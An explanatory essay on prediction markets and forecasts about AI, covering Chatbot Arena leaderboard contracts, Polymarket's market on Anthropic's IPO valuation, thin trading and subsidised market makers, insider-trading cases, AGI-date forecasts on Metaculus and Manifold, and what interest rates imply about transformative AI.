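Polymarket's traders bet on which company will have the top-ranked language model at the end of a month, which model will rank first on a particular day, and when OpenAI will release its next one. They also bet on companies' decisions. On 10 October 2026, they gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training before the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). (Contracts on the arrival of AGI exist too, but they can run for years.)

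On Kalshi, traders bet on which companies will announce an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. On 19 October, they gave Anthropic a 75% chance of announcing one in 2026. It was the only company above 50% among 23 open contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%* (2026). Anthropic filed its prospectus a week later.

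*AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market* (Webster, 2026) describes a regulated market on AI's wider impact on people and businesses, which Crypto.com set up with PYMNTS, a payments news site.

AI's effects on society, such as job losses, are harder to turn into contracts than rankings or share prices. An exchange could offer a contract that pays $1 if official statistics show US unemployment above 6% next December, but a recession unrelated to AI could also push unemployment past 6%. A contract on layoffs that employers attribute to AI would track AI's effect more directly, but it would rely on employers' own explanations, and a company may blame AI rather than admit that sales are poor. An exchange could also make the unemployment contract conditional, by refunding every trade unless AI first passes some test. As with any conditional forecast, the price might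 still not isolate AI's effect, because whatever made AI pass the test might also have affected employment.

### How a leaderboard decides which model is best

Polymarket's market on the best AI model at the end of June 2026 had a separate contract for each company. Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* gives the rules for one of them, which was apparently a spare slot for a competitor that nobody had named when the market opened. The outcome depends on which model has the highest score on the text leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a public website, at noon Eastern time on 30 June. The contract on that model's owner pays $1, and the others pay nothing. If two companies tie, the one that comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI.

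Under the rules, if the leaderboard is offline at noon, the market also stays open and settles on the first check after the leaderboard returns, according to *Which company has best AI model end of June?* on Polymarket Explorer, a site that lists Polymarket's rules and trading records. These are very good resolution criteria, because two people who looked at the leaderboard at the right moment could hardly disagree about who had won.

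They might still disagree about which model was best. A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores on a scale like that of chess ratings. If one model's score is d points above another's, the chance that a voter prefers it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means voters prefer the leader 64% of the time, and a lead of five points means they prefer it 50.7% of the time. The market pays the same in both cases. A company could win with a model that voters barely prefer to the runner-up, and the result would not distinguish traders who had expected a near tie from those who had expected a large lead.

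The June market used the leaderboard with "style control" off. Style control is a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, which influence voters regardless of content. With the adjustment on, a different company could come first. Voters also can't reliably judge answers to questions they don't understand. The text leaderboard covers single conversations, so it gives a trader little evidence of whether a model could spend a day repairing software, what it would cost to run, or whether a company has a better model it hasn't released.

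Prices in this market also depend heavily on timing. If everyone agrees that company B's next model will beat company A's current one, and B is equally likely to release it on 20 June or 5 July, B's contract is worth about 50 cents. A reader who took that price as a measure of the two companies' research would think they were level, when traders are only unsure about the release date.

In another market on the same leaderboard, traders bet on which individual model would rank first on 20 June. Any model not listed when the market opened counted as "Other", so a trader who expected a particular unlisted model to win had to buy a contract covering all unlisted models. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* describes contracts on a series of score levels. These are more informative because their prices together give forecasts across a range of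 scores instead of a single winner. The scores are still relative, though. If the top score rises by 50 points, voters prefer the new leader to the old one about 57% of the time, but this doesn't show what new tasks the model can do.

### The contract on Anthropic's valuation

On 19 August 2026, Polymarket opened *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a market on Anthropic's value at the close of its first day as a public company. The table shows the market's prices and trading in early November. The prices for selling a Yes contract are calculated from No prices, since buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents.

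| Value at first close | Displayed chance | Cost of buying Yes | Proceeds from selling Yes | Total trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.25 trillion | 2% | 2.4¢ | 0.6¢ | $12,323 |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 6% | 7.8¢ | 5.1¢ | $19,467 |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 66% | 68.3¢ | 62.7¢ | $67,976 |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 18% | 21.0¢ | 15.0¢ | $127,216 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 7% | 11.1¢ | 3.2¢ | $52,326 |
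| $2.25–2.50 trillion | Under 1% | 0.6¢ | 0.3¢ | $17,232 |
| $2.50 trillion or more | Under 1% | 0.3¢ | 0.2¢ | $12,378 |
| No IPO by the end of 2027 | 2% | 2.5¢ | 0.7¢ | $10,447 |

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed at $97 on 19 November. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) valued the company at $1.3 trillion, while *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, put the value at roughly $1.75 trillion. Both figures are defensible. The lower one includes only existing shares. The higher one is "fully diluted", meaning it also includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options.

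Polymarket based the company's value on existing shares. On the morning of the listing, Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%*, calculated that the price would have to reach about $113 for that value to be $1.5 trillion, which implies about 13.3 billion shares. At $97 each, those shares were worth $1.29 trillion, so the contract on $1.25–1.50 trillion should have paid out under Polymarket's formula. In early November, traders had given that outcome a chance of about 6%.

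The result was also close to a boundary. Below about $94 a share, the contract on values under $1.25 trillion would have won.

The wording of the rules mattered more than usual here because reliable sources published both $1.3 trillion and $1.75 trillion. For a smaller Polymarket market on the same event, Polymarket Explorer gives the formula as shares outstanding times the first day's closing price. The official source was the stock exchange's listing page, or "another reliable source" if that page didn't display the figure. The formula supports the lower number, but a trader could not have known that from the market's name alone.

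| Date in 2026 | Chance of $1.25–1.50 trillion | Chance of more than $1.50 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| About 19 October | 8% | 90% |
| Early November | 6% | About 91% |
| 18 November | 40% | At most 60% |
| 19 November, before the close | 62% | 28% |

The collapse in the last column came despite good news about Anthropic, which had just sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had originally proposed. At the top of that range, existing shares were worth only about $1.04 trillion, so a first close above $1.5 trillion would have required a 45% jump. Duprey attributes the gap to the method of counting shares. Many traders had probably been betting on the fully diluted value reported in the news, and noticed the counting rule only as the listing approached.

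By that measure, they were nearly right. The fully diluted value at the close was almost exactly on the boundary between the ranges they had given 66% and 18%. A future on Anthropic's value from another exchange, MNX, supports this reading. It was priced at $1.739 trillion on 18 November, according to Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*. If that contract covers all potential shares, its traders expected a share price of about $96.

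The early November prices, though, were a poor forecast of the event defined in the rules. They score about 1.34 on the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, while giving all eight outcomes an equal chance would have scored 0.88. The prices on the morning of the listing score 0.22. Prices can evidently be badly wrong when traders misunderstand the contract, even if they understand the company well.

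### Thin trading

24/7 Wall St. argued that investors couldn't ignore the 40% chance of a pause in Anthropic's training, because the people betting had real money at risk. The amount of money is at least as important, because one person can set the price of a contract with little trading, and nobody else may find it worth correcting.

Many AI contracts are thinly traded. The market on which model would be top on 20 June attracted 105 traders and about $8,000, according to Polymarket Explorer. The contracts on Arena's top score by the end of the year had 378 traders and $89,000. In the larger market on Anthropic's valuation, people had traded only about $319,000 in two and a half months, before an IPO in which investors bought around $81 billion of shares.

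Thinly traded markets have a wide gap between buying and selling prices. In early November, Polymarket displayed a 7% chance that Anthropic would close at $2.00–2.25 trillion, which was the midpoint between the 11.1 cents a buyer had to pay and the 3.2 cents a seller could get. Buying a Yes contract on each of the eight outcomes cost $1.14 and was sure to return $1. Selling one of each brought in 88 cents and was sure to cost $1. Prices could therefore be wrong by several points without giving anyone a guaranteed profit for correcting them. The gap also allows a site to show different probabilities for the same outcome, and Polymarket's page gave the favourite a 62.8%, a 66% and a 68% chance in different places.

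Trading in small markets also earns too little to justify research. Even a skilled trader who took part in every trade on the 20 June contract and made 10% on each would earn only $800 in total, and few people would spend a week studying release schedules for that. Without better-informed traders, the price stays unreliable, and organisations that might have used it have no reason to follow it.

### A market maker that pays for information

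Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a solution in the early 2000s. A sponsor who wants a forecast pays for a computer program that is always willing to trade. The program raises its price after each purchase of Yes and lowers it after each purchase of No. If traders have bought x Yes contracts and y No contracts, the program uses the cost function

C = b × ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b))

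A trader pays the amount by which the purchase increases C. The price of the next small purchase of Yes is e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)), which starts at 50 cents because x and y both start at zero. The sponsor chooses b. With a larger b, traders must spend more to move the price, and the sponsor may lose more.

With b = $1,000, the steps are as follows.

| Movement in price | Yes contracts bought | Cost | Average price paid |
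|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 1,386 | $916 | 66¢ |
| 80% to 90% | 811 | $693 | 85¢ |
| 90% to 99% | 2,398 | $2,303 | 96¢ |

If trading stops at 80% and the event happens, the sponsor takes in $916, pays out $1,386, and loses $470. If the price reaches 99% and the event happens, the loss is $683. The loss cannot exceed b × ln 2, or $693, however far traders push the price. For a question with eight outcomes, like the one on Anthropic's value, the limit is b × ln 8, or $2,079.

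The sponsor's expected loss pays traders for what they know. Someone who correctly believes that an event is 80% likely when the price is 50% should buy until the price reaches 80%. The contracts cost $916 and are worth $1,109 on average, for an expected profit of $193, which is low pay for a week's work. With b = $50,000, the same trader could expect about $9,600, and the sponsor would risk at most about $34,700. A government department could buy a forecast of next year's hacking benchmarks for less than many consultants' reports cost.

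Atanasov and colleagues found that an automated trader of this kind made the geopolitical tournament's market more accurate, especially on new questions. AI contracts are often new and thinly traded, so they could well benefit too.

A subsidy also attracts insiders and manipulators. An employee who knows the answer is Yes can push the price from 50% to 99% and collect $683, nearly the whole subsidy, without doing any forecasting. Someone who only wants to mislead can also use the program. If the true chance is 50%, pushing the price to 80% costs $916 for contracts worth $693 on average. The manipulator can expect to lose $223, which is cheap if the false price ends up in the news. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back down, but only if they are paying attention.

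### Calibration of prices on AI

The large studies of Kalshi and Polymarket prices provide little evidence about AI contracts, because technology was either a tiny share of the data or not a separate category. Their results for all contracts are a reasonable starting point, but politics and sport dominate many exchanges and have little in common with the release of a language model.

Measuring the calibration of AI contracts precisely would take a long time. A researcher would need about 340 independent events with prices near 70 cents to distinguish a five-point error, like the one Le found in Kalshi's more distant prices, from luck. A monthly question about the best model would take 28 years to supply that many, even if one contract stood at 70 cents every month. The months also aren't independent, because a company that leads in May has a good chance of leading in June.

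A researcher could make more progress by combining several kinds of AI question, grouping related contracts, and comparing prices at fixed times before settlement, such as 30 days and seven days. Traders who buy the leading company's contract an hour before the leaderboard is checked are mostly relying on the ranking already posted, and including their trades would make the market look much better at forecasting than it is.

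### Bets by people who know the answer

Some traders in AI contracts have inside information and don't need to forecast. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on Polymarket and similar sites. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

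The same report covers an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket's records are public, though they identify traders only by digital wallet address. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on each account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. The table gives the best-described cases, along with one that The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 and one from a criminal case against a Google engineer.

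| Event | Suspicious trading | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI, 2023 | One new wallet, which never traded again | Over $16,000 |
| Launch of OpenAI's browser | 13 new wallets bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before | Not given |
| Release of GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Four accounts bet on a release by 13 December, two days after the actual date | Over $13,000 |
| Google's list of top searches for 2025 | One account risked about $2.75 million | About $1.2 million |

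The 13 wallets bet nearly as much as the total traded on Anthropic's valuation by early November. That is strong evidence that someone had a tip, but it doesn't show how many people did, because one person can open 13 wallets. The evidence from single accounts is weaker, because thousands of people open new accounts and bet on AI news, and some will win by luck and never return. To judge how suspicious a winning account is, an investigator needs to know how many similar accounts lost.

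Outsiders can also learn a release date honestly, for instance by finding an unreleased model's name in the code of a company's website, and their trades would look much like an employee's.

### The case against a Google engineer

In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Google software engineer Michele Spagnuolo (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that he traded on confidential data between October and December 2025 under the name AlphaRaccoon. The contracts concerned search data, but an employee of an AI company could likewise use confidential information to bet on a model's release.

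Spagnuolo's alleged bets included one that the singer d4vd would be the most-searched person of 2025. According to Google's statement in Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*, the information was marketing material that he accessed with a tool open to all employees. If so, thousands of people could have looked up the answer. He is charged with commodities fraud, which carries a maximum of 10 years in prison, and with wire fraud and money laundering, which carry a maximum of 20 years each.

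In *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain that the main US rule on trading event contracts with secret information, Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), prohibits fraud and deception. Traders generally break it only if they deceptively obtain or use confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Commodities law allows farmers and oil companies to trade on what they know about their own crops and wells, as they always have. But an employee who has promised to keep a company's secrets could break the rule by trading on them.

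On 2 September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), their motion does not flatly deny that he used internal information. They argue that the bets were ordinary gambling and not swaps, a type of financial contract that commodities law covers. If a bet on internet searches is a swap, they say, then so is a bet on a local ping-pong match. They also argue that US law doesn't reach an Italian citizen who traded from Switzerland on a platform run, at least formally, from Panama, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

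A parallel case may settle part of this first. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, has pleaded not guilty to using classified information to bet on the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026), which covers an October hearing in the case, reports that he had helped plan the operation. By December, he was due to stand trial with the question about swaps still open, according to *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026).

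Whether the courts treat event contracts as swaps will matter for AI contracts. Under US law, a swap can depend on an event with economic consequences. The release of a model or a company's value at its IPO fits that description more easily than a singer's popularity, and the top place on a leaderboard is somewhere in between. If the courts decide that such bets aren't swaps, the CFTC's rule against fraud may not protect the people who trade them, and the exchanges' own rules will become more important. Levin and colleagues note that some exchanges already ban more than the government could prosecute.

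### Whether insiders help

People who defend insider trading in prediction markets argue that prices are meant to inform the public. If the public wants to know when a model will come out, they say, the best-informed people should be free to trade because their bets make the price more accurate. Critics object that these bets take money from other traders.

A small example illustrates both arguments. Suppose a contract on a release stands at 50 cents and 100 people are about to trade. Ten of them work for the company and know the answer. The other 90 know nothing useful, and half of them buy while half sell. If the answer is Yes, there will be 55 purchases and 45 sales. If it is No, there will be 45 purchases and 55 sales. A purchase is therefore weak evidence for Yes, and someone who sells to the next buyer must charge 55 cents to break even on average. After five more purchases than sales,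 a price that reflected these trades would be about 73 cents, so everyone watching the market would have learned something from the insiders.

With 40 insiders among the 100, the break-even price rises to 70 cents for selling and falls to 30 cents for buying. An outsider who has studied the question and thinks the chance is 60% would have bought at 55 cents but won't buy at 70, so they leave the market, as do most outsiders like them.

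How much insider trading matters depends on the question. Employees know nearly everything about a release two days away, so outsiders have little to add. But nobody knows which company will lead in a year, and careful outsiders may forecast that as well as anyone. If insiders have driven them off the exchange, prices could be excellent in the last 40 hours before a launch but poor for the rest of the year, when planners need them.

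Trading by insiders could still reveal valuable information, because companies often know a model's benchmark scores months before the public does. If employees had traded on the GPT-4 score that the Hypermind participant knew before it was public, governments would have had earlier warning of the jump. But a government that wants early warning can require companies to report their test results, which would be fairer and would include details that a price leaves out. Companies can also collect their employees' forecasts in an internal market, which keeps the information inside the company.

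Employees who trade on inside information can harm their employers in ways beyond spoiling a surprise. If a price jumps before a launch, competitors can use it to decide when to bring their own launches forward. A company that suspects leaks may tell fewer people about its plans, including people who should check them. And an employee who tests a model for dangerous abilities should not have a financial stake in when it is released.

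Exchanges and companies have begun to restrict such bets. The Information reports that more companies are extending their bans on trading shares with confidential information to cover prediction markets. Washenko (2026), in *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets*, describes the employment check that Kalshi announced in June 2026 as possibly "a minor hurdle" for determined cheats. An employee can lie about their job or pass a tip to a friend. The check still has some value, because it removes the excuse of not knowing the rules, and a false answer is evidence of deception. Polymarket's public records also let investigators trace the money after the event. In both US cases, the authorities acted after the trader had allegedly been paid.

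### Bettors who can change the outcome

Levin and colleagues distinguish the use of confidential information from what they call structural risk, the danger that a trader can influence the event itself. An engineer who has bet on a release by 13 December can work late to meet the date, or, having bet against it, can find a fault that needs another week to fix. The market would then partly cause the outcome it was meant to forecast, and the company might release a model too early, or delay one, for reasons nobody else could see. Contracts on dismissals, security breaches or a pause in training create the same temptation with more serious consequences.

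The danger of manipulation depends on how hard the outcome is to change and how much a bettor could win. Nobody would have tried to move Anthropic's closing share price to win a market with a few hundred thousand dollars of trading. A leaderboard is much easier to influence because anyone can cast the votes that determine it.

If a model has won half of its 10,000 comparisons against equally rated opponents, about 150 extra votes in its favour would raise its score by roughly five points, which could be enough to change the leader in a close race. A cheat would have to recognise the model's answers without seeing its name. If the model appears in one comparison out of 50, collecting those votes would take about 7,300 comparisons. A program could do this much more easily than a person, so the result depends on how well Chatbot Arena detects automated voting. Small markets offer some protection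 because a share of the $8,000 on the 20 June contract would not justify the effort.

Companies have a stronger motive than bettors to influence the ranking, since first place is good advertising, and they can do it without casting a vote. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. That version reached second place on Chatbot Arena, while the publicly released version later ranked far lower. Even honest testing can mislead if a company tries many versions and publishes the best result. If ten versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by about five points up or down, the highest scorer will look about eight points better than it is until more votes correct it. Traders who expect this will rightly buy that company's contract, even though its model is no better.

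Exchanges could make last-minute manipulation harder by settling on the average score over all of June, or on the score at a random moment revealed afterwards. The price would also depend less on whether a model came out on the 29th or the 1st. Neither change would stop an employee from betting on a release date they help decide, so the exchange has to know who is trading those contracts.

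## Markets and crowd forecasts on the arrival date of AGI

Since August 2020, about 1,900 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which is a question on Metaculus. In late 2026, their median date was 15 April 2030. Metaculus forecasters stake no money. Traders on Manifold bet play money on a copy of the question, while contracts on real-money exchanges such as Kalshi pay in dollars. Staking money usually makes people more careful, but it also distorts the price if the payout is years away or might come when money is no longer useful.

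### How the date has moved

The median Metaculus forecast for AGI's arrival moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. The table shows the later part of that change, using the page of the question's author, Barnett (2020), and values that Manifold and Longterm Wiki recorded.

| Time of the forecast | Median date | Years still to wait |
|---|---|---|
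| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 |
| 24 December 2025 | May 2033 | 7.4 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| Late 2026 | 15 April 2030 | 3.4 |

The last column better shows how much opinion has changed. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, a median wait of 50 years would imply an annual chance of 1.4%. A wait of eight years would imply 8%, and a wait of 3.4 years 18%.

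The forecast date has sometimes moved later. An older Metaculus snapshot, with 1,499 forecasters, has a median of April 2030, and the middle half of the forecast runs from October 2026 to April 2038. The crowd's forecast later moved to 2033 before returning to 2030.

Manifold's copy of the question, with only 23 traders, has shown an expected date in 2036. This may disagree with Metaculus less than it seems to, because Manifold displays the mean, and a small chance that AGI takes until the 2080s makes the mean later than the median.

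### A Turing test and a model Ferrari

Manifold's market of the same name reproduces the Metaculus criteria. A single system has to meet all of them.

| Requirement | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Average of 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject | Average almost certainly reached; the minimum is harder to confirm |
| 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer each | Almost certainly within reach |
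| Pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges are told to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine | No well-known demonstration |
| Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions | No well-known demonstration |
| Do all of this as one system, able for example to describe its progress while it builds the car | No well-known demonstration |

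Sarma and colleagues report that several models had scored above 86% on MMLU by 2024. Systems have since improved greatly on much harder exams. However, a system that answered every question correctly would still miss the 75% minimum in a subject if more than a quarter of the answers in that subject's key were wrong.

The date therefore depends mostly on the conversation and the car. If the two are independent and equally likely, an even chance of both by April 2030 requires a 71% chance of each (0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50). The same forecaster would give an earlier date if the car were not required.

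The question can be settled by a direct demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that their system meets all the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. A company's statement could therefore resolve the question as Yes without a public demonstration. The official date would be the day the system and its abilities were first made public, even if the vote took place much later.

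Sarma and colleagues argue that criteria like these probably make the platforms' dates earlier than those in expert surveys, because a checkable target is narrower than what most people mean by AGI, and so easier to reach. A system could pass the exams, hold a two-hour conversation and build a toy car without being able to run a company's accounts for a year. LEAP's panel, which had to consider nearly all the tasks in every desk job, gave a middle estimate of 2050 in spring 2026, when the Metaculus median was around 2032. Some of that gap may come from differences between the respondents rather than the definitions. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of a "yes" at 76%, but only seven people had traded in it, and its creator will decide the answer.

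Narrow criteria can also delay a date. Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, with four tests: a short Turing test, a test of what pronouns refer to, the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises a post in which the business professor Ethan Mollick said that systems had passed all but the game by February 2026. To pass the game test, a system must learn to explore all 24 rooms from less than 100 hours of play, which AI companies have little commercial reason to attempt.

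The forecasts moved later as this became clear. In Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, the median was December 2026 in an older snapshot and October 2027 by late October 2025. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on No because of the game and the rule that one system must pass everything.

### Forecasts that don't fit together

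Related questions on Metaculus show how much the wording matters. Most of these values come from *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), which listed them together in late October 2025. The last comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), which found that the forecast had stayed above 95% since autumn 2023.

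| Question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | October 2027 |
| Time from weakly general AI to superintelligence | 33 months |
| First general AI | June 2033 (middle half: October 2028 to June 2045) |
| Human-level machine intelligence before 2040 | Over 95% |

Adding the first two forecasts gives a date of about July 2030 for superintelligence, three years before the forecast date for the first general AI. The crowd also gave a 25% chance that general AI would come after June 2045, but less than a 5% chance that human-level intelligence would come after 2040.

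The mismatch is partly because different people answered each question. Only 332 had forecast the gap before superintelligence, compared with about 1,800 for general AI. Medians also don't strictly add up, even when the same people answer. The requirement to build a model car may account for much of the rest, since a machine could outthink everyone and still lack robot hands good enough to build one. But some forecasters probably respond to a question's name more than to its criteria, and the median doesn't show how many do.

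### Money tied up for ten years

Suppose a contract on a real-money exchange pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived by then, and safe investments earn 4% a year. A safe investment would grow 1.48-fold in that time (1.04¹⁰), so the contract is worth buying only if its expected payout is at least 1.48 times its price.

At a price of 50 cents, a Yes share needs an expected payout of at least 74 cents to match the safe investment, so someone buys it only if they believe AGI has at least a 74% chance. No also costs 50 cents, so someone buys it only if they put AGI at 26% or less. Everyone in between does better with the safe investment, including people who think the price is off by 20 points.

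More generally, with a price of p and growth of G, a trader who believes the probability is q should

buy Yes if q > G × p
buy No if 1 − q > G × (1 − p)

The gap between the two limits is G − 1, or 48 percentage points over ten years, at any price that keeps both limits between 0% and 100%. Each contract needs a buyer of Yes and a buyer of No, so two traders who both plan to hold until the contract settles will trade only if their probability estimates differ by at least 48 points.

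The effect is worst for long shots. Suppose Yes costs 10 cents and the true chance is 3%. A trader who knows this can buy No for 90 cents and expect 97 cents in ten years. But 90 cents in a safe investment would grow to $1.33 in that time, so the trader has no reason to correct the price. Even if the event were impossible, buying No would return only about 1.1% a year.

| Years until payout | Beliefs at which nobody trades at 50 cents | Highest price at which an impossible event goes uncorrected |
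|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48–52% | 4¢ |
| 3 | 44–56% | 11¢ |
| 5 | 39–61% | 18¢ |
| 10 | 26–74% | 32¢ |

A few enthusiasts can keep the price of a ten-year contract at 30 cents even if the event won't happen, because betting against it ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. If a news site reported that price as a 30% chance, it would be misleading readers, since the price would mostly reflect interest rates.

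Traders don't have to hold a contract until it settles. Someone who expects good news about AI next month can buy Yes today and sell it afterwards, giving up only a month's interest. This keeps prices moving when opinion changes, but the trader is then forecasting what the next buyer will pay. Long-dated questions tie up play money too, because a Manifold trader with a stake in a question about 2036 can't use it on questions that settle next week.

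An exchange can remove the distortion by paying interest on positions. The buyer of a 50-cent contract would earn 24 cents in interest over the ten years, so anyone who thought the chance was above 50% would gain from buying Yes. In the long-shot example, No would earn 43 cents in interest on top of an expected payout of 97 cents. The total of $1.40 is more than the $1.33 from the safe investment, so traders would profit from correcting the price. However, the interest has to match what traders can earn elsewhere. Someone who expects 8% a year from shares would still want more than 4%.

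### Payouts that nobody can spend

A second distortion is specific to events as large as AGI, and interest doesn't help with it. A contract on AGI may pay out when money is useless, either because people are dead or because machines provide everything they want.

Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the settlement date, and money becomes useless in a fifth of the cases where it does. The chances are then 40% that AGI arrives and money still matters, 10% that it arrives and money doesn't, and 50% that it doesn't arrive. Traders who care only about money they can spend will ignore the middle case. A Yes contract at price p gains them 1 − p in 40% of cases and loses them p in 50%, so they break even when

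0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.5 × p

which gives a price of 44 cents. All the traders could agree that AGI has a 50% chance, and the price would still be six points too low. If money became useless in half of the cases where AGI arrives, the price would be 33 cents, and if it became useless in four-fifths, 17 cents.

The bias can also push the price above the true probability. A person who expects to lose their job to AGI might value a dollar twice as much if AGI arrives, and would buy Yes as insurance. If all traders valued money this way and believed the chance was 50%, the price would be 67 cents. To recover a probability from a price, an observer would need to know how much traders expect to need money after AGI, which is at least as hard to forecast as the date.

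### Bets paid in advance

One remedy is for the doubter to pay first. For example, a doubter could give a believer $100 today, and the believer would repay $200 in ten years unless AGI had arrived. The believer can spend the $100 while money is still useful. Ignoring interest, a believer who puts the probability of AGI by then at 60% expects to repay $80, and a doubter who puts it at 40% expects to get back $120. The break-even probability is 50%, whatever happens to money after AGI, because nobody owes anything once it has arrived.

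Paying in advance works only if both people would otherwise have spent the $100 straight away. If the doubter would have saved it, the savings would be useful in 90% of cases, so a doubter who puts AGI at 50% needs to get back only $90 on average, which means a repayment of $180. The believer won't offer more, since they could spend their own savings or take out an ordinary loan, and those also cost them nothing if money becomes useless. A repayment of $180 corresponds to a probability of 44%, the same figure as before, so paying in advance corrects nothing for people who can save and borrow freely.

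A bet in which the doubter pays now and the believer repays $200 in ten years if AGI hasn't arrived can still help a believer who has no savings and can't get a loan. But a doubter should hesitate to trust such a person with a ten-year debt. If the doubter thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the believer won't pay, the repayment has to rise from $200 to $222. An outsider who saw only the higher figure would think the bettors considered AGI more likely. An exchange could demand the $200 as security, but then the believer would have nothing extra to spend.

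### Interest rates as a forecast

Ordinary interest rates may already contain a forecast of AI if people who expect AGI can borrow from a bank. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 post and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon or to die soon. When they save less, there is less money to lend, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

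The standard formula for the real interest rate r is

r = ρ + σ × g

where g is the growth rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the risk of death, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a mixture of lean and rich years. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues take as the mark of transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either such AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or the bond market was badly wrong, in which case investors could profit by betting on higher rates.

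They considered share prices a poorer guide. Good news about AI may raise companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, and a greater risk of extinction lowers share values.

The 31% example assumes that everyone is certain. The next table gives results for when people are uncertain, using the same values of ρ and σ. The price of a ten-year bond is an average over possible futures, weighted by how much people would value the money in each.

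| Outlook for the next ten years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year for certain | 3.0% |
| 10% chance of 30% growth every year, otherwise 2% | 4.0% |
| 10% chance of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | 4.1% |
| 50% chance of 30% growth every year, otherwise 2% | 9.3% |
| 50% chance of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | 9.9% |

Interest rates reveal little about whether investors expect the best outcome or the worst, because an extra dollar is worth almost nothing in either. A 10% chance of an AI boom also adds only one percentage point to real rates, and the American 30-year real rate rose by more than that between March and December 2022, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. On this model, low rates are good evidence that investors were not confident of transformative AI within ten years, but weak evidence that they gave it less than a 10% chance.

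The link between growth and interest rates has reasonable support. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth, and Chow and colleagues found a similar pattern using surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries. The evidence on extinction is more indirect, because it comes from people who expected to die while the world went on. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more, and people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

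### Bond yields around model releases

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, later researchers looked at how rates change when news about AI arrives. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined 15 release dates of major models in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around these dates. The 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. It again finds that yields fell, by over 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and that the fall lasted about six weeks.

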